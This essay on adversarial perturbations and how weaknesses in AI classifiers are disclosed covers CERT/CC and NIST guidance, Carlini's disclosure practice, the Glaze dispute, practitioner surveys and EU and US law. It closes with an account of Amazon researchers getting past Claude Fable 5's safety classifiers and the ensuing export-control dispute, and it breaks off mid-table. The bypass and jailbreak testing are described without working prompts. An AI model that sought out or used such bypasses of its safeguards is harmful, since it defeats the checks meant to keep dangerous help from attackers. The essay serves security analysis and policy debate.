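A hypothetical company receives 100,000 email attachments a day, 1,000 of them malicious. A classifier blocks 95 per cent of the malicious files and no harmless ones. Every file it passes then runs on an isolated computer, where a second program monitors its behaviour. This program flags 90 per cent of the remaining malware and 0.1 per cent of harmless files. Analysts must approve each flagged file before anyone receives it, and they can review 200 a day.

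| Files per day | Ordinary day | Attack defeats the classifier | Attack defeats both checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious files that pass the classifier | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious files held for analysts | 45 | 900 | 0 |
| Harmless files held for analysts | 99 | 99 | 99 |
| Malicious files delivered | 5 | 100 | 1,000 |

In the second case the classifier catches nothing, yet the system still stops 90 per cent of the malware. The number of files waiting for analysts jumps from 144 to 999, which reveals the attack. The analysts can identify what the new files have in common, and engineers can block the rest. The system is adequate if the company can repair the damage from about 100 malicious files in the meantime.

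That result depends on what the company does with files the analysts don't have time to check. If it delivers them at the end of the day to avoid delays, 799 unchecked files reach employees, and about 720 of them are malicious. The 100 malicious files that both checks missed bring the total to about 820.

The second check also has to fail on different files from the first. An attacker who can buy both products can alter a file until it passes both, for example by delaying its harmful behavior until a day after it arrives. All 1,000 copies then get through. The analysts get no warning, because their queue falls from 144 files to 99, as it might on a quiet day.

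Even five malicious files on an ordinary day are too many if one of them can shut down a hospital. Some systems also have no time for human review. An analyst cannot check a stop sign while a car is approaching the junction, so any second check has to come from the car's other sensors, a stored map or a driver who is already paying attention.

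## Why specialists call it a known limitation and what they disclose

The company with the malware filter could prepare for an attack only because it knew its classifier might miss every altered file. The kind of fault this weakness is determines who should tell a company about it, and whether anyone has to. It could be one of four kinds, each of which makes someone different responsible for acting.

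| Kind of fault | Meaning | Example in a malware filter | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bug in one product | The product does not do what its makers intended | A programming error makes the filter skip very large files | The makers, by correcting the code |
| Vulnerability of a method | Products built with the method tend to share the weakness | Someone can alter a malicious file until the classifier passes it | Researchers, by finding a better method |
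| Limitation | The product works as designed, but only within certain bounds | The filter is not safe as the only check on attachments | The company that uses it, by adding other checks |
| Defect | The product falls short of what buyers may rightly expect | The seller advertised that the filter stops altered files | The maker, who answers for the harm |

The same weakness can be a vulnerability, a limitation and a defect. If a malware classifier lets altered malware through, its method has a vulnerability, which the company using it has to treat as a limitation. The weakness is also a defect if the seller promised that the classifier would stop such files. A maker who calls the weakness a "known limitation" may therefore be describing the method correctly and still have a duty to warn buyers.

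### The CERT/CC note of 2020

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University collects reports of software flaws and helps makers fix them. On 19 March 2020, it published Vulnerability Note VU#425163, the closest thing to an official notice of the weakness. Its notes usually concern particular products, but this one describes "a vulnerability in the algorithm" and covers all neural networks trained by gradient descent.

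CERT/CC wrote that it knew of no specific practical solution. It recommended adversarial training along with the layers of protection any software needs. It warned that cleaning the input or hiding the gradient does not work against an attacker who knows about the defence. The note thus describes a vulnerability of a method and advises users to treat it as a limitation.

The note does not cover whether any product is defective. CERT/CC named and notified no vendors because the note is generic. It added that vendors seldom disclose which algorithms they use, so a reader may not be able to tell whether a particular product is affected.

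The note's severity score is 0 out of 10, but every entry behind the score is blank, including how difficult the attack is and what damage it does, so the score does not mean the weakness is harmless. CERT/CC explained that the impact varies with the application. The same weakness can cause a misread road sign or a mislabelled holiday photograph, so no single score would fit. Anyone who sorts notes by severity will still find this one at the bottom.

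Ordinary software flaws get an identification number and a severity rating. A flaw in Internet Explorer, for example, was rated 7.5 in 2020. *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) listed the lack of such tracking and scoring among the gaps in machine-learning security. A month later, the CERT/CC note gave adversarial perturbations an identification number but no usable severity rating.

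### Testing the formal claim

CERT/CC also stated the vulnerability mathematically. Suppose a neural network trained by gradient descent gives an input x the label y. According to the note, one can find another input x′ that differs from x by less than "some arbitrary" ε but gets an arbitrarily different label.

The claim is false if "arbitrary" means any distance, however small. The scores of an ordinary neural network change continuously with the input, so when one class scores highest, a small enough change to the input leaves it highest. Likewise, in the earlier linear classifier with 10,000 coordinates, an input with a sum of 200 keeps its label under any change of less than 0.02 per coordinate, because such changes lower the sum by less than 200. A digital photograph cannot be changed by less than one brightness step.

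Cohen and colleagues published certified radii for randomised smoothing a year before the note, which does not mention the method. Those radii contradict the same reading. The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier and not to the trained network inside it, but the continuity argument covers the network itself.

If "arbitrary" means only that some suitable distance exists, the claim is true but nearly trivial. At a large enough distance, x′ can be a real photograph of something else, so even a perfect classifier would count as vulnerable.

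The evidence supports the claim that attackers can almost always make an ordinary image-recognition network misclassify a photograph by making a change too small for people to notice. Robustness certificates hardly weaken this claim, because the changes they guarantee against in photographs are so small.

CERT/CC also overstated the problem in the note's plain-language version, writing that this type of algorithm "can always be fooled or manipulated if the adversary can interact with it". The simple network that learned to tell two spheres apart perfectly is a counterexample, although nobody would need it in practice. Gradient descent isn't the underlying cause either, because a naive Bayes spam filter gets its weights by counting words and fails in much the same way. CERT/CC acknowledged that other kinds of machine learning exist and limited the note to this one.

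These errors make little difference to CERT/CC's advice, which is sound. They would matter if a maker cited the note as proof that no classifier could have done better, because the note does not prove this.

### NIST's position

NIST classifies the weakness as a type of attack called evasion. Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), gives evasion the identifier NISTAML.022 and black-box evasion a separate one, so that people can refer to the same attack in different products. Vassilev and colleagues write that machine-learning systems "remain vulnerable to attacks that can cause spectacular failures". They describe ways to reduce the risk and the limits of the widely used methods.

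The taxonomy makes no recommendation on how much risk is acceptable, because the answer depends on the application. It also states that its guidance is voluntary and creates neither a legal requirement nor a legal defence, so a maker cannot use it to excuse a product that fails.

Vassilev was blunter in an interview for Nextgov/FCW's *NIST releases finalized guidelines on protecting AI from attacks* (2025), saying that all models are vulnerable and that attacks are more numerous and more powerful than the available mitigations. NIST asked researchers to develop better mitigations, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations*.

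Vassilev (2025) argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* that some limits are permanent, extending Gödel's incompleteness theorem to AI security. Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. In June 2026, NIST (2026) presented a proof based on Gödel's logic to support a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update AI systems.

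This kind of limit concerns what a fixed set of safeguards can achieve in principle. It does not by itself establish how large a change an attacker needs or how long it takes to find one. It therefore supports the advice to keep monitoring, but it cannot show how vulnerable a particular image classifier is.

NIST published a draft of the next edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* on 9 November 2026 (Hamin and colleagues, 2026). The draft still lists evasion as a keyword. According to NIST's bulletin that day (NIST, 2026), it concentrates on attacks on agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The public can comment until 18 December.

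### Carlini's rule for publishing attacks

A researcher who finds a way to defeat a classifier has to decide whom to tell and when. The usual practice for software is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. In *Why I attack*, Carlini (2024) keeps to this practice when a repair is possible but favours publishing at once when it is not, because a delay only lets more people come to rely on something broken.

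The standard example is a break in a widely used encryption method. Designers could replace the method, but they could not protect the encrypted files that attackers had already copied. Many cases fall between this extreme and an ordinary website flaw, and the table shows how Carlini handled several of them.

| Flaw | Was a repair possible? | What Carlini did |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in browser extensions with millions of users | Yes for each extension, but not for the whole class | Let developers fix the extensions, then published |
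| Attacks on machine-learning models in 2018 | Hardly anyone used the models | Told the designers and published |
| Buying expired web domains to plant images in training data | Yes, by checking that the images had not changed | Published after the owners of the datasets added checks |
| Copying part of an OpenAI model through its public interface | Yes, by changing the interface | Published after OpenAI made the change |
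| Extracting training data from ChatGPT | Yes, by changing the interface | Gave OpenAI 90 days |
| Breaking schemes that encrypt private training data | No, because the encrypted data were already public | Published as soon as possible |

Several of these cases involve a fixable instance of a general problem that nobody can fix. Carlini gives the maker time to deal with the instance, then publishes so that others can avoid the general problem.

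The same approach works for adversarial perturbations. The general weakness has no known fix, so researchers have no reason to keep it secret. But if someone finds a pattern that fools a particular company's system, the company may be able to block that pattern or add another safeguard, and should hear about it first. Papernot and colleagues first notified the three companies whose services they had tested.

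Another case shows that the decision to disclose depends on more than whether a flaw can be repaired. As a student at the University of California, Berkeley, Carlini found a way to change other students' enrolment, and could have combined it with a flaw in the university's email system to unenrol every student who opened a message. The flaw was in principle simple to fix, but everyone who had built the system had left. Carlini kept it secret for four years because publishing would have helped attackers immediately, students could not stop using the system, and no other university was likely to adopt it.

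So the rule also depends on whether the people warned can act on the warning. If neither the maker nor the users can do anything, and new users are unlikely, immediate publication mainly helps attackers.

### The Glaze dispute

Glaze, a tool from Ben Zhao's research group at the University of Chicago, uses adversarial perturbations for protection. Artists apply it to their images before posting them online, so that AI models trained on those images learn badly from them. Whoever wants to train the model is then the one trying to defeat the perturbation.

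In 2024 Carlini co-wrote a paper showing that fairly simple techniques remove the perturbation well enough to train a good model. The researchers sent Zhao's group a draft to check for errors but did not wait for an improved version of Glaze.

Carlini gives two reasons. Artists cannot change images that other people have already downloaded, so an improved version would protect only new work. Someone who wants to copy an artist's style can also download the protected images, wait months for a way to remove the protection, and then train on them. On this view, every day of delay would have led more artists to publish images they believed were safe.

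Zhao objected publicly. According to Carlini, Zhao wrote about the matter on a Discord chat server with 15,000 members, and believes that Carlini does not care about improving security. Carlini replies that someone has to show which defences fail before anyone can fix them.

The Glaze team warns on its website that a future method might overcome the tool and leave already published art unprotected. The team presents Glaze as a necessary first step that can help artists while slower legal and regulatory efforts take effect.

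Both sides therefore accept that the protection may fail. They disagree about how valuable temporary protection is and who is harmed by publishing a method of removing it. Publication helps artists who have not yet posted their work and are willing to hold it back, but it harms artists whose images are already online if the people who want to copy them would not have found the method themselves.

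If removal is quite easy, as Carlini claims, others would probably have found the method soon, which is a reason to publish it. But many artists have to show their work online to earn a living, so, like the Berkeley students, they may have no practical way to act on the warning. Nobody has measured how many artists changed what they posted or how many copyists used the method, so we don't know which group was larger.

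### Disclosure when no repair exists

In *Securing AI*, a 2022 policy brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Lohn and Hoffman argue that disclosure rules written for ordinary software put too much emphasis on repairs. US government policy, for example, expects makers to repair the flaws they are told about, but repairs for machine learning are often partial, expensive or unavailable.

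In one competition to make image classifiers more robust, the winner trained on more than a billion additional images. Its accuracy fell from 79 to 62 per cent, and attacks still succeeded more than half the time. In another case, OpenAI found an error affecting its language model GPT-3 but decided it was not serious enough to justify retraining, which would have cost an estimated $4.6 million.

A repair can also make a different attack easier. Lohn and Hoffman describe a hypothetical defence that stops attackers from hiding a tank in an image but makes it easier to add one that isn't there. Some users may be better off refusing the repair, but they need to know about both attacks to make that choice sensibly.

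Lohn and Hoffman recommend that disclosures address users and their security staff as well as makers, and that they put more weight on measures other than repairs. A phone owner who learns that someone can fool the face-recognition lock can switch it off or keep sensitive data elsewhere. The lock adapts to its owner's face, so an attack that works on one phone may fail on another, and users may have to test their own systems.

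For this reason, they want disclosures to include working attacks more often. They consider this less risky than disclosing working attacks on ordinary software, because attacks on classifiers often fail outside the laboratory. The 2024 tests on commercial cars, in which most attacks failed, support this view. The argument has weakened since AI agents learned to break many published defences, because a less skilled attacker may now be able to adapt a fragile attack.

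The brief also reports that the British government does not disclose flaws in software it considers "vulnerable-by-design", on the grounds that fixing one flaw in such software brings no security benefit. Lohn and Hoffman warn that if governments applied the same reasoning to machine learning, users of many more systems could remain unaware of the risks.

The British reasoning is sound when the only purpose of disclosure is to get a flaw repaired, but it overlooks what users can do for themselves. Britain's National Health Service was particularly exposed to the 2017 WannaCry attack because it still relied on old Windows XP computers, for which no patch was available. An organisation in that position can replace the computers or disconnect them from the network, but only if someone there knows they are unsafe.

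### Where a researcher can report a flaw

A researcher who finds a weakness in an AI system may not know where to report it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. It defines a "flaw" as any condition or behaviour that allows a violation of a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not anyone has exploited it. This definition covers all four kinds of fault.

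Most existing systems accept less. The table compares the four company programmes in the study with CERT/CC's reporting form.

| Reporting system | What it accepts | Required fields | Anonymous reports? | Allows public disclosure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Google's programme for AI vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 8–9 | No | Yes |
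| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Vulnerabilities in its own systems | 4 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's form for reporting content | Safety incidents in its own systems | 6–9 | No | No |
| CERT/CC | Vulnerabilities in any system | 13 | Yes | Yes |

It is hard to tell from outside which reports each disclosure programme covers. Google distinguishes four kinds of prompt attack, which use text to make a model misbehave, but its vulnerability programme accepts reports on only three. Reports about prohibited content go through a different channel. OpenAI has more than one way to report the same type of problem. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know about the OpenAI and Anthropic programmes, and even fewer knew about CERT/CC.

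Reporting to each company separately works better for a bug in one product than for a vulnerability in a method that many products use. Someone who found an adversarial example that transfers to three companies' models would have to file three reports, each on a form with different questions. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors, even when a competitor's model might have the same flaw.

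FLARE-AI, presented in June 2026, is an open-source form intended to connect these systems. It begins with three questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. Because merely possessing or sending such material can be a crime, the form directs those reports to the proper authorities. For other reports, it selects further questions based on the answers. Only six fields are required, and the fullest version has 30.

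The researcher can download the finished report or send it to several developers, security agencies and public databases at once. The report is machine-readable, so software can suggest recipients, such as the developer of the model named in the report.

This would help most with the part of disclosure that Lohn and Hoffman found neglected, since a public database can reach users whom a developer's private inbox does not. But Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports or faster action. So far, security researchers have tried early versions on flaws they had already found, which revealed confusing terms and missing answer options. Even with a common form, companies can still refuse a report or decline to publish their response. A database of unrepaired flaws could also help attackers, a risk the team reduces by not storing reports itself.

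### The argument that there is nothing to disclose

A maker might reason that there is nothing left to disclose because specialists have known about adversarial perturbations for more than a decade. The maker would have to assume that everyone concerned already knows, that a notice is useless without a fix, and that another example adds nothing to the general fact.

The claim about repairs would be enough by itself, because a useless notice is not worth giving even to people who have never heard of the weakness. If that claim is false, the argument depends on both of the others, because a general warning would have value for people who had never heard of the weakness, and a specific report would have value if it contained new information.

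### What practitioners know

Studies have found that not everyone who builds or protects classifiers knows about this limitation. Siva Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed the developers and security staff responsible for machine learning at 28 organisations. Eighteen were large, and 22 worked in sensitive fields such as finance, health care and government. Only 5 of the 28 reported a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they did not have the right tools to protect their systems.

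Many security analysts in that study assumed that widely used machine-learning software, such as TensorFlow and PyTorch, had built-in protection against these attacks. They were used to ordinary software, which they expect large companies to test before publishing. Some organisations that bought machine learning as a service expected the provider to handle robustness.

*Industrial practitioners' mental models of adversarial machine learning* (Bieringer, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 15 people at European start-ups, most of whom had doctorates. Participants often confused attacks on a model with ordinary break-ins. One started with an altered input and ended up talking about access keys. Seven doubted that real attackers had the motive or ability to attack their models, and four thought responsibility lay with someone else, such as a client or another team.

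Some participants were protected without realising it. Several had people check the classifier's output to improve quality, which also makes an attack harder. They might remove these checks to save money if nobody tells them about this second benefit.

*Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy* (Mink, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) reports interviews with 21 data scientists and engineers recruited through the freelance website Upwork. Nearly half had never heard of attacks on machine learning. Only one had put any defence in place, and none monitored their models for such attacks.

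Three participants had come across the subject in university courses and could name a threat, but couldn't describe a concrete defence. Others had learned about it by chance from podcasts or social media. One participant, who worked on military intelligence, saw attacks regularly but said the subject "sounds like a boogeyman to a lot of engineers". This participant estimated that about one practitioner in ten could read the research papers.

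The most recent and smallest study, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 12 professionals, some of them recruited at a conference in 2023. It reports that concern about attacks was associated with education and work experience in security, but not with experience in machine learning.

That contrast is weak. A link at least as strong would arise by chance 3.5 per cent of the time for work experience in security and 5.6 per cent of the time for work experience in machine learning. These figures fall on either side of the usual 5 per cent threshold, but with only 12 people they are practically the same. It is more telling that seven of the eight participants who had used neural networks knew convolutional networks, the type targeted in many of the best-known attacks on images, yet only four of the eight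 thought these networks might have security problems.

None of these samples represents all practitioners. Siva Kumar and colleagues included no start-ups, Bieringer and colleagues spoke only to people at small companies because two large ones refused, and freelancers on Upwork tend to be young. Most of the interviews are at least three years old, and awareness may have grown as AI has spread. Still, every study suggests that not everyone concerned knows about the limitation. The people interviewed build or protect such systems for a living, so those who only buy them probably know less.

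Companies sometimes know about the weakness and still do not act on it. When Siva Kumar and colleagues asked organisations which attack would harm them most, ten answered data poisoning and two answered adversarial examples. *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022), a survey of practitioners, concludes that incidents involving machine learning are less common than other security incidents. As the earlier cost calculation showed, a company may be right to spend its money elsewhere, but it can only make that choice if it knows about the weakness.

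### What a notice achieves without a repair

The malware filter shows how a warning can help a company make a better decision even when nobody can improve the classifier. When an attack defeats the classifier but not the second check, far fewer malicious files reach employees if the company holds back every file its analysts have not reviewed.

A notice has to give the user enough information to make such a decision. The company would not have learned from "This product uses machine learning and may make mistakes" that an attacker can make the classifier fail on every file at once. One engineer told Siva Kumar and colleagues that no system is likely to be immune, but added, "I need to know confidence levels and expected performance". The engineer also wanted to know how the system might fail and what the worst result of an attack would be.

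A classifier's maker can disclose much about this limitation without revealing a working attack. It can publish the classifier's accuracy under a named attack, along with the perturbation budget and what the attacker was assumed to know. Since measured robust accuracy is only an upper limit on true robustness, the maker should also state whether anyone has tried an adaptive attack. It can also recommend a second check that does not depend on the same features of the input.

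A notice without a repair is sometimes useless to the people a system affects. Berkeley students had to use the enrolment system whatever they knew about it, and a person whose face a door camera misidentifies usually cannot add a second check. In such cases, the notice is useful to whoever operates the system, because the operator can change how it works or stop using it.

### What one more example adds

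The CERT/CC note leaves open most of what an operator would want to know. It states that the kind or amount of access an attacker needs "is not always clear" and that the computing time ranges from seconds to weeks. The owner of a particular camera or car cannot tell from the note whether that product is easy to attack.

A report about a specific product can give owners information that a general warning does not. Tests on four commercial car models revealed a danger in one model that the general warning had not established, and gave owners of the other three some evidence that the attacks tested would fail on their cars.

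A company cannot make its classifier immune to all perturbations, but it can block a pattern that has already worked, retrain the classifier on it, or limit how many queries a user may send. Because attackers reuse what works, blocking one successful file may prevent most of the harm.

Another demonstration that PGD defeats an undefended network on CIFAR-10 would teach specialists nothing new and would not affect users. Carlini privately reported about a hundred ordinary website flaws and never published most of them, because other people had nothing to learn from them. The same reasoning applies to an adversarial example once the operator has blocked it, if it reveals no new method and other products are unlikely to fail in the same way.

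## What the public, governments and the law expect to be told

Researchers and security bodies write mostly for people who build or operate classifiers. Someone whose face a camera scans, or whose bank uses a fraud filter, usually learns about the weakness only if the maker or operator discloses it, by choice or because the law requires it.

### Surveys of the public and of experts

*How the US Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (Pew Research Center, 2025) compares the views of 5,410 US adults, surveyed in August 2024, with those of 1,013 AI experts, surveyed between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had taken part in AI conferences, so they do not represent everyone in the field. Fifty-six per cent of them expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17 per cent of the public. But similar shares of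 the public (58 per cent) and the experts (56 per cent) worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI than that it would go too far.

In Britain, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 people in late 2024. Seventy-two per cent said laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI. Eighty-eight per cent thought it important for the government or regulators to be able to stop the use of a product that posed a risk of serious harm.

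Answers to the two surveys are indirect evidence that many people want someone other than the maker to oversee AI systems. Neither survey asked about inputs designed to defeat a classifier, or whether a company should publish a weakness it cannot fix. The answers also do not show how much detail people want, or whether they would accept more false alarms in return for better protection against attacks.

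### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces or sort job applications. Spam and malware filters are usually not in this group. Cars have their own approval rules, so these requirements do not apply directly to a car's sign-recognition system.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, this must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for adversarial examples, which the article mentions by name. It sets no perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, so a maker does not have to build a classifier that nobody can defeat.

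Under Article 13, the maker must give the organisation that uses the system instructions for use that state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity at which the maker tested it. The instructions must also describe any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect those levels. A well-known weakness is plainly a known circumstance, so it would be hard to justify leaving one out on the grounds that specialists already know about it. A maker of face-recognition software who reported 99 per cent accuracy but did not mention patterned spectacle frames would have difficulty showing that the instructions were complete.

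These instructions go to the operator. Article 13 does not require the maker to give them to the people whose faces the system scans.

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments known as the digital omnibus postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and medical devices. Since August 2025, separate rules in the Act have required makers of the most capable general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing and to report serious incidents to the authorities.

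If a classifier causes harm, the new Product Liability Directive may apply. It covers products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. A person who suffers injury, property damage or loss of private data can claim compensation from the maker without proving negligence, but must show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect.

Under the directive, a maker escapes liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced scientific knowledge available while the product was under the maker's control. Member states may restrict this defence. It will hardly help with adversarial perturbations in general, because researchers have described them in neural networks since 2013. Proving that nobody could have repaired the defect is not enough. A maker who argues that no classifier is immune would have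 to do so earlier in the case, to show that buyers were not entitled to expect immunity, and what the maker told them would then matter a great deal.

### The position in the United States

No general federal law requires makers to disclose that attackers can defeat a classifier, and NIST's guidance is voluntary. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive claims, so a seller who advertises that a filter stops altered files takes a greater legal risk than one who makes no such claim. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents, but it does not cover most classifiers.

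*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a policy proposal, would add federal rules for the most capable models. Government agencies would define hazard levels and the safeguards for each, much as they do for nuclear sites and dangerous pathogens. Independent examiners would check the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties.

In June 2026 the US government had no such rules to apply. When it decided that a newly released AI model was unsafe because someone had got past its safety classifiers, it used export controls.

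### The launch of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Mythos only to selected organisations that defend important software, through its Project Glasswing programme. It made Fable available to everyone, with safety classifiers that check for requests about cyberattacks, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user gets a notice.

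Anthropic's launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports a test in which the classifiers kept Fable from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Nobody in that test tried to evade the classifiers, so the result corresponds to clean accuracy. It also reports tests that involved attackers. Outside researchers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unblocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. An external partner tried 30 public jailbreak techniques, and Fable still refused every harmful request made in a single message. However, the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

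In the announcement, Anthropic also warned in general terms that it was "likely impossible to completely prevent universal jailbreaks". It aimed to make them so slow and costly that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale.

The warning mentioned only universal jailbreaks. A careful reader could infer that narrower ones were also possible, since a company that cannot rule out universal jailbreaks cannot promise perfect resistance. But the warning did not indicate how often narrow jailbreaks would be found or how much harm they could do, and the dispute that followed was about a narrow one.

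### The directive of 12 June

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and promptly told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the finding reached the government almost by accident. On Thursday 11 June, Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so that day, and added that the cyber capabilities of all the leading models, not just Anthropic's, were a concern.

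Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. But an Anthropic source said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat.

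Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get government approval before making Fable or Mythos available to anyone abroad, or to any foreign national in the United States. US rules treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

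The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* suggests the most likely legal basis was the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department had used this power fairly often for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China, but never so broadly. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the legal institute LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because it relied on powers that were not designed for publicly accessible AI systems.

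### The government's case

David Sacks, who advises the Trump administration on AI, gave its account on X the next day, which Tom's Hardware summarises in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both Anthropic and the government had found a way round the barrier between the consumer model and the cyber capabilities of Mythos. By his account, the administration asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and he refused. The administration then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic had fixed it.

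Sacks also accused Anthropic of inconsistency. He said the company claimed to put safety first and had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, yet had put keeping its consumer product online ahead of safety. He argued that a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon is clearly serious.

Another official told Axios that the government had singled out this model because competing models did not reach the level Mythos had set and so were not national security threats. The official said any model that did reach it would have to go through the administration, so that the government could first strengthen its own defences. A source familiar with the government's thinking said it would never have issued the order if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the finding as isolated.

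The officials already distrusted Anthropic. A few weeks earlier, according to Axios' *They screwed us*, they had threatened export controls after learning that it had given Mythos to a foreign organisation that the White House said had direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party. An official also complained that Anthropic "knew a jailbreak could happen" and released Fable anyway. According to Herrera and Nolan's summary of a Washington Post report, the National Security Agency had been pressing for emergency controls before Fable's release.

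Much of this case holds up even if the bypass turned out to be minor. Anthropic had said publicly that the underlying model was dangerous without safeguards, and those safeguards were the main difference between Fable and Mythos. An official who heard on Thursday that someone had got past them could not know by Friday how much of the protection the same method could defeat. If it could defeat all of it, attackers could do lasting damage, whereas a company that takes a model offline can later restore it.

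### Anthropic's case

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, published the same evening, disputes that the finding was serious. It says that the bypass was narrow, that a demonstration had revealed only a few minor, previously known software flaws, and that other public models could find the same flaws without any bypass. Anthropic argued that withdrawing a product used by hundreds of millions of people for such a reason would, if applied as a general standard, "essentially halt all new model deployments".

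Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. It said it had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. A source close to the company denied to Axios that it had refused to resolve the issue. According to the same report, Anthropic says it had explicit government approval to release Fable, and a source close to the company said it had withdrawn the foreign organisation's access to Mythos without any threat of export controls.

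Sacks denied any link with Anthropic's earlier disputes with the government. The government had labelled the company a supply-chain risk in February, after it refused to let the Pentagon use its models unless autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance were excluded. Just Security notes that this led some people to suspect the government was singling Anthropic out, and that the Commerce Department could end the speculation by publishing its reasons.

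Katie Moussouris, who heads the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote, arguing that the researchers had obtained the kind of help that defenders need (quoted in Ma, 2026, *'It's not a jailbreak'*). She is an outside expert, but Anthropic chose whom to show the report to.

### A bypass or every bypass

Sacks said publicly that Anthropic had to fix one bypass, but according to press accounts cited by Herrera and Nolan, officials in the talks wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass. Many security experts replied that all AI models can be jailbroken in some way and that there is no known technical fix.

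The two demands are very different because a company can usually block a known technique and check the fix by retrying the technique, but it cannot currently show that no other technique exists. The experts' reply describes what anyone has achieved so far and does not depend on the impossibility theorems.

Senior Anthropic staff met officials in Washington, but by 16 June the talks had ended without agreement. Two days later, Politico reported that the sides were working on a deal that included a joint method for judging future jailbreaks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos to a set of US organisations. In a letter quoted in *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick cited "significant progress" and the company's commitment to work on standards for security assessments. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

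### The repair

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a new safety classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. In the rest, the company says, the model may give information that is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary programming and debugging.

The 99 per cent figure is for one technique, so it is weak evidence about adaptive attacks. An attacker could also keep retrying the known technique, but Anthropic stores Fable's traffic for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

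Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the old safeguards, which the government had found inadequate on 12 June.

The announcement also compares Fable with other models. Many less capable ones, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same software flaws as Fable did in Amazon's report. Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one flaw, and at least eight other models, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could do the same.

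The exploit code strengthens the government's case, since Anthropic's statement of 12 June had mentioned only the discovery of flaws. But the comparison supports the company's view that an attacker would have gained little from this result.

### The safety margin

A safety classifier has to draw its boundary through requests that look much alike. A programmer who asks for help in finding a security flaw may want to repair it or exploit it. Anthropic divides requests about cybersecurity into four groups:

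| Group | Example | What the classifiers should do |
|---|---|---|
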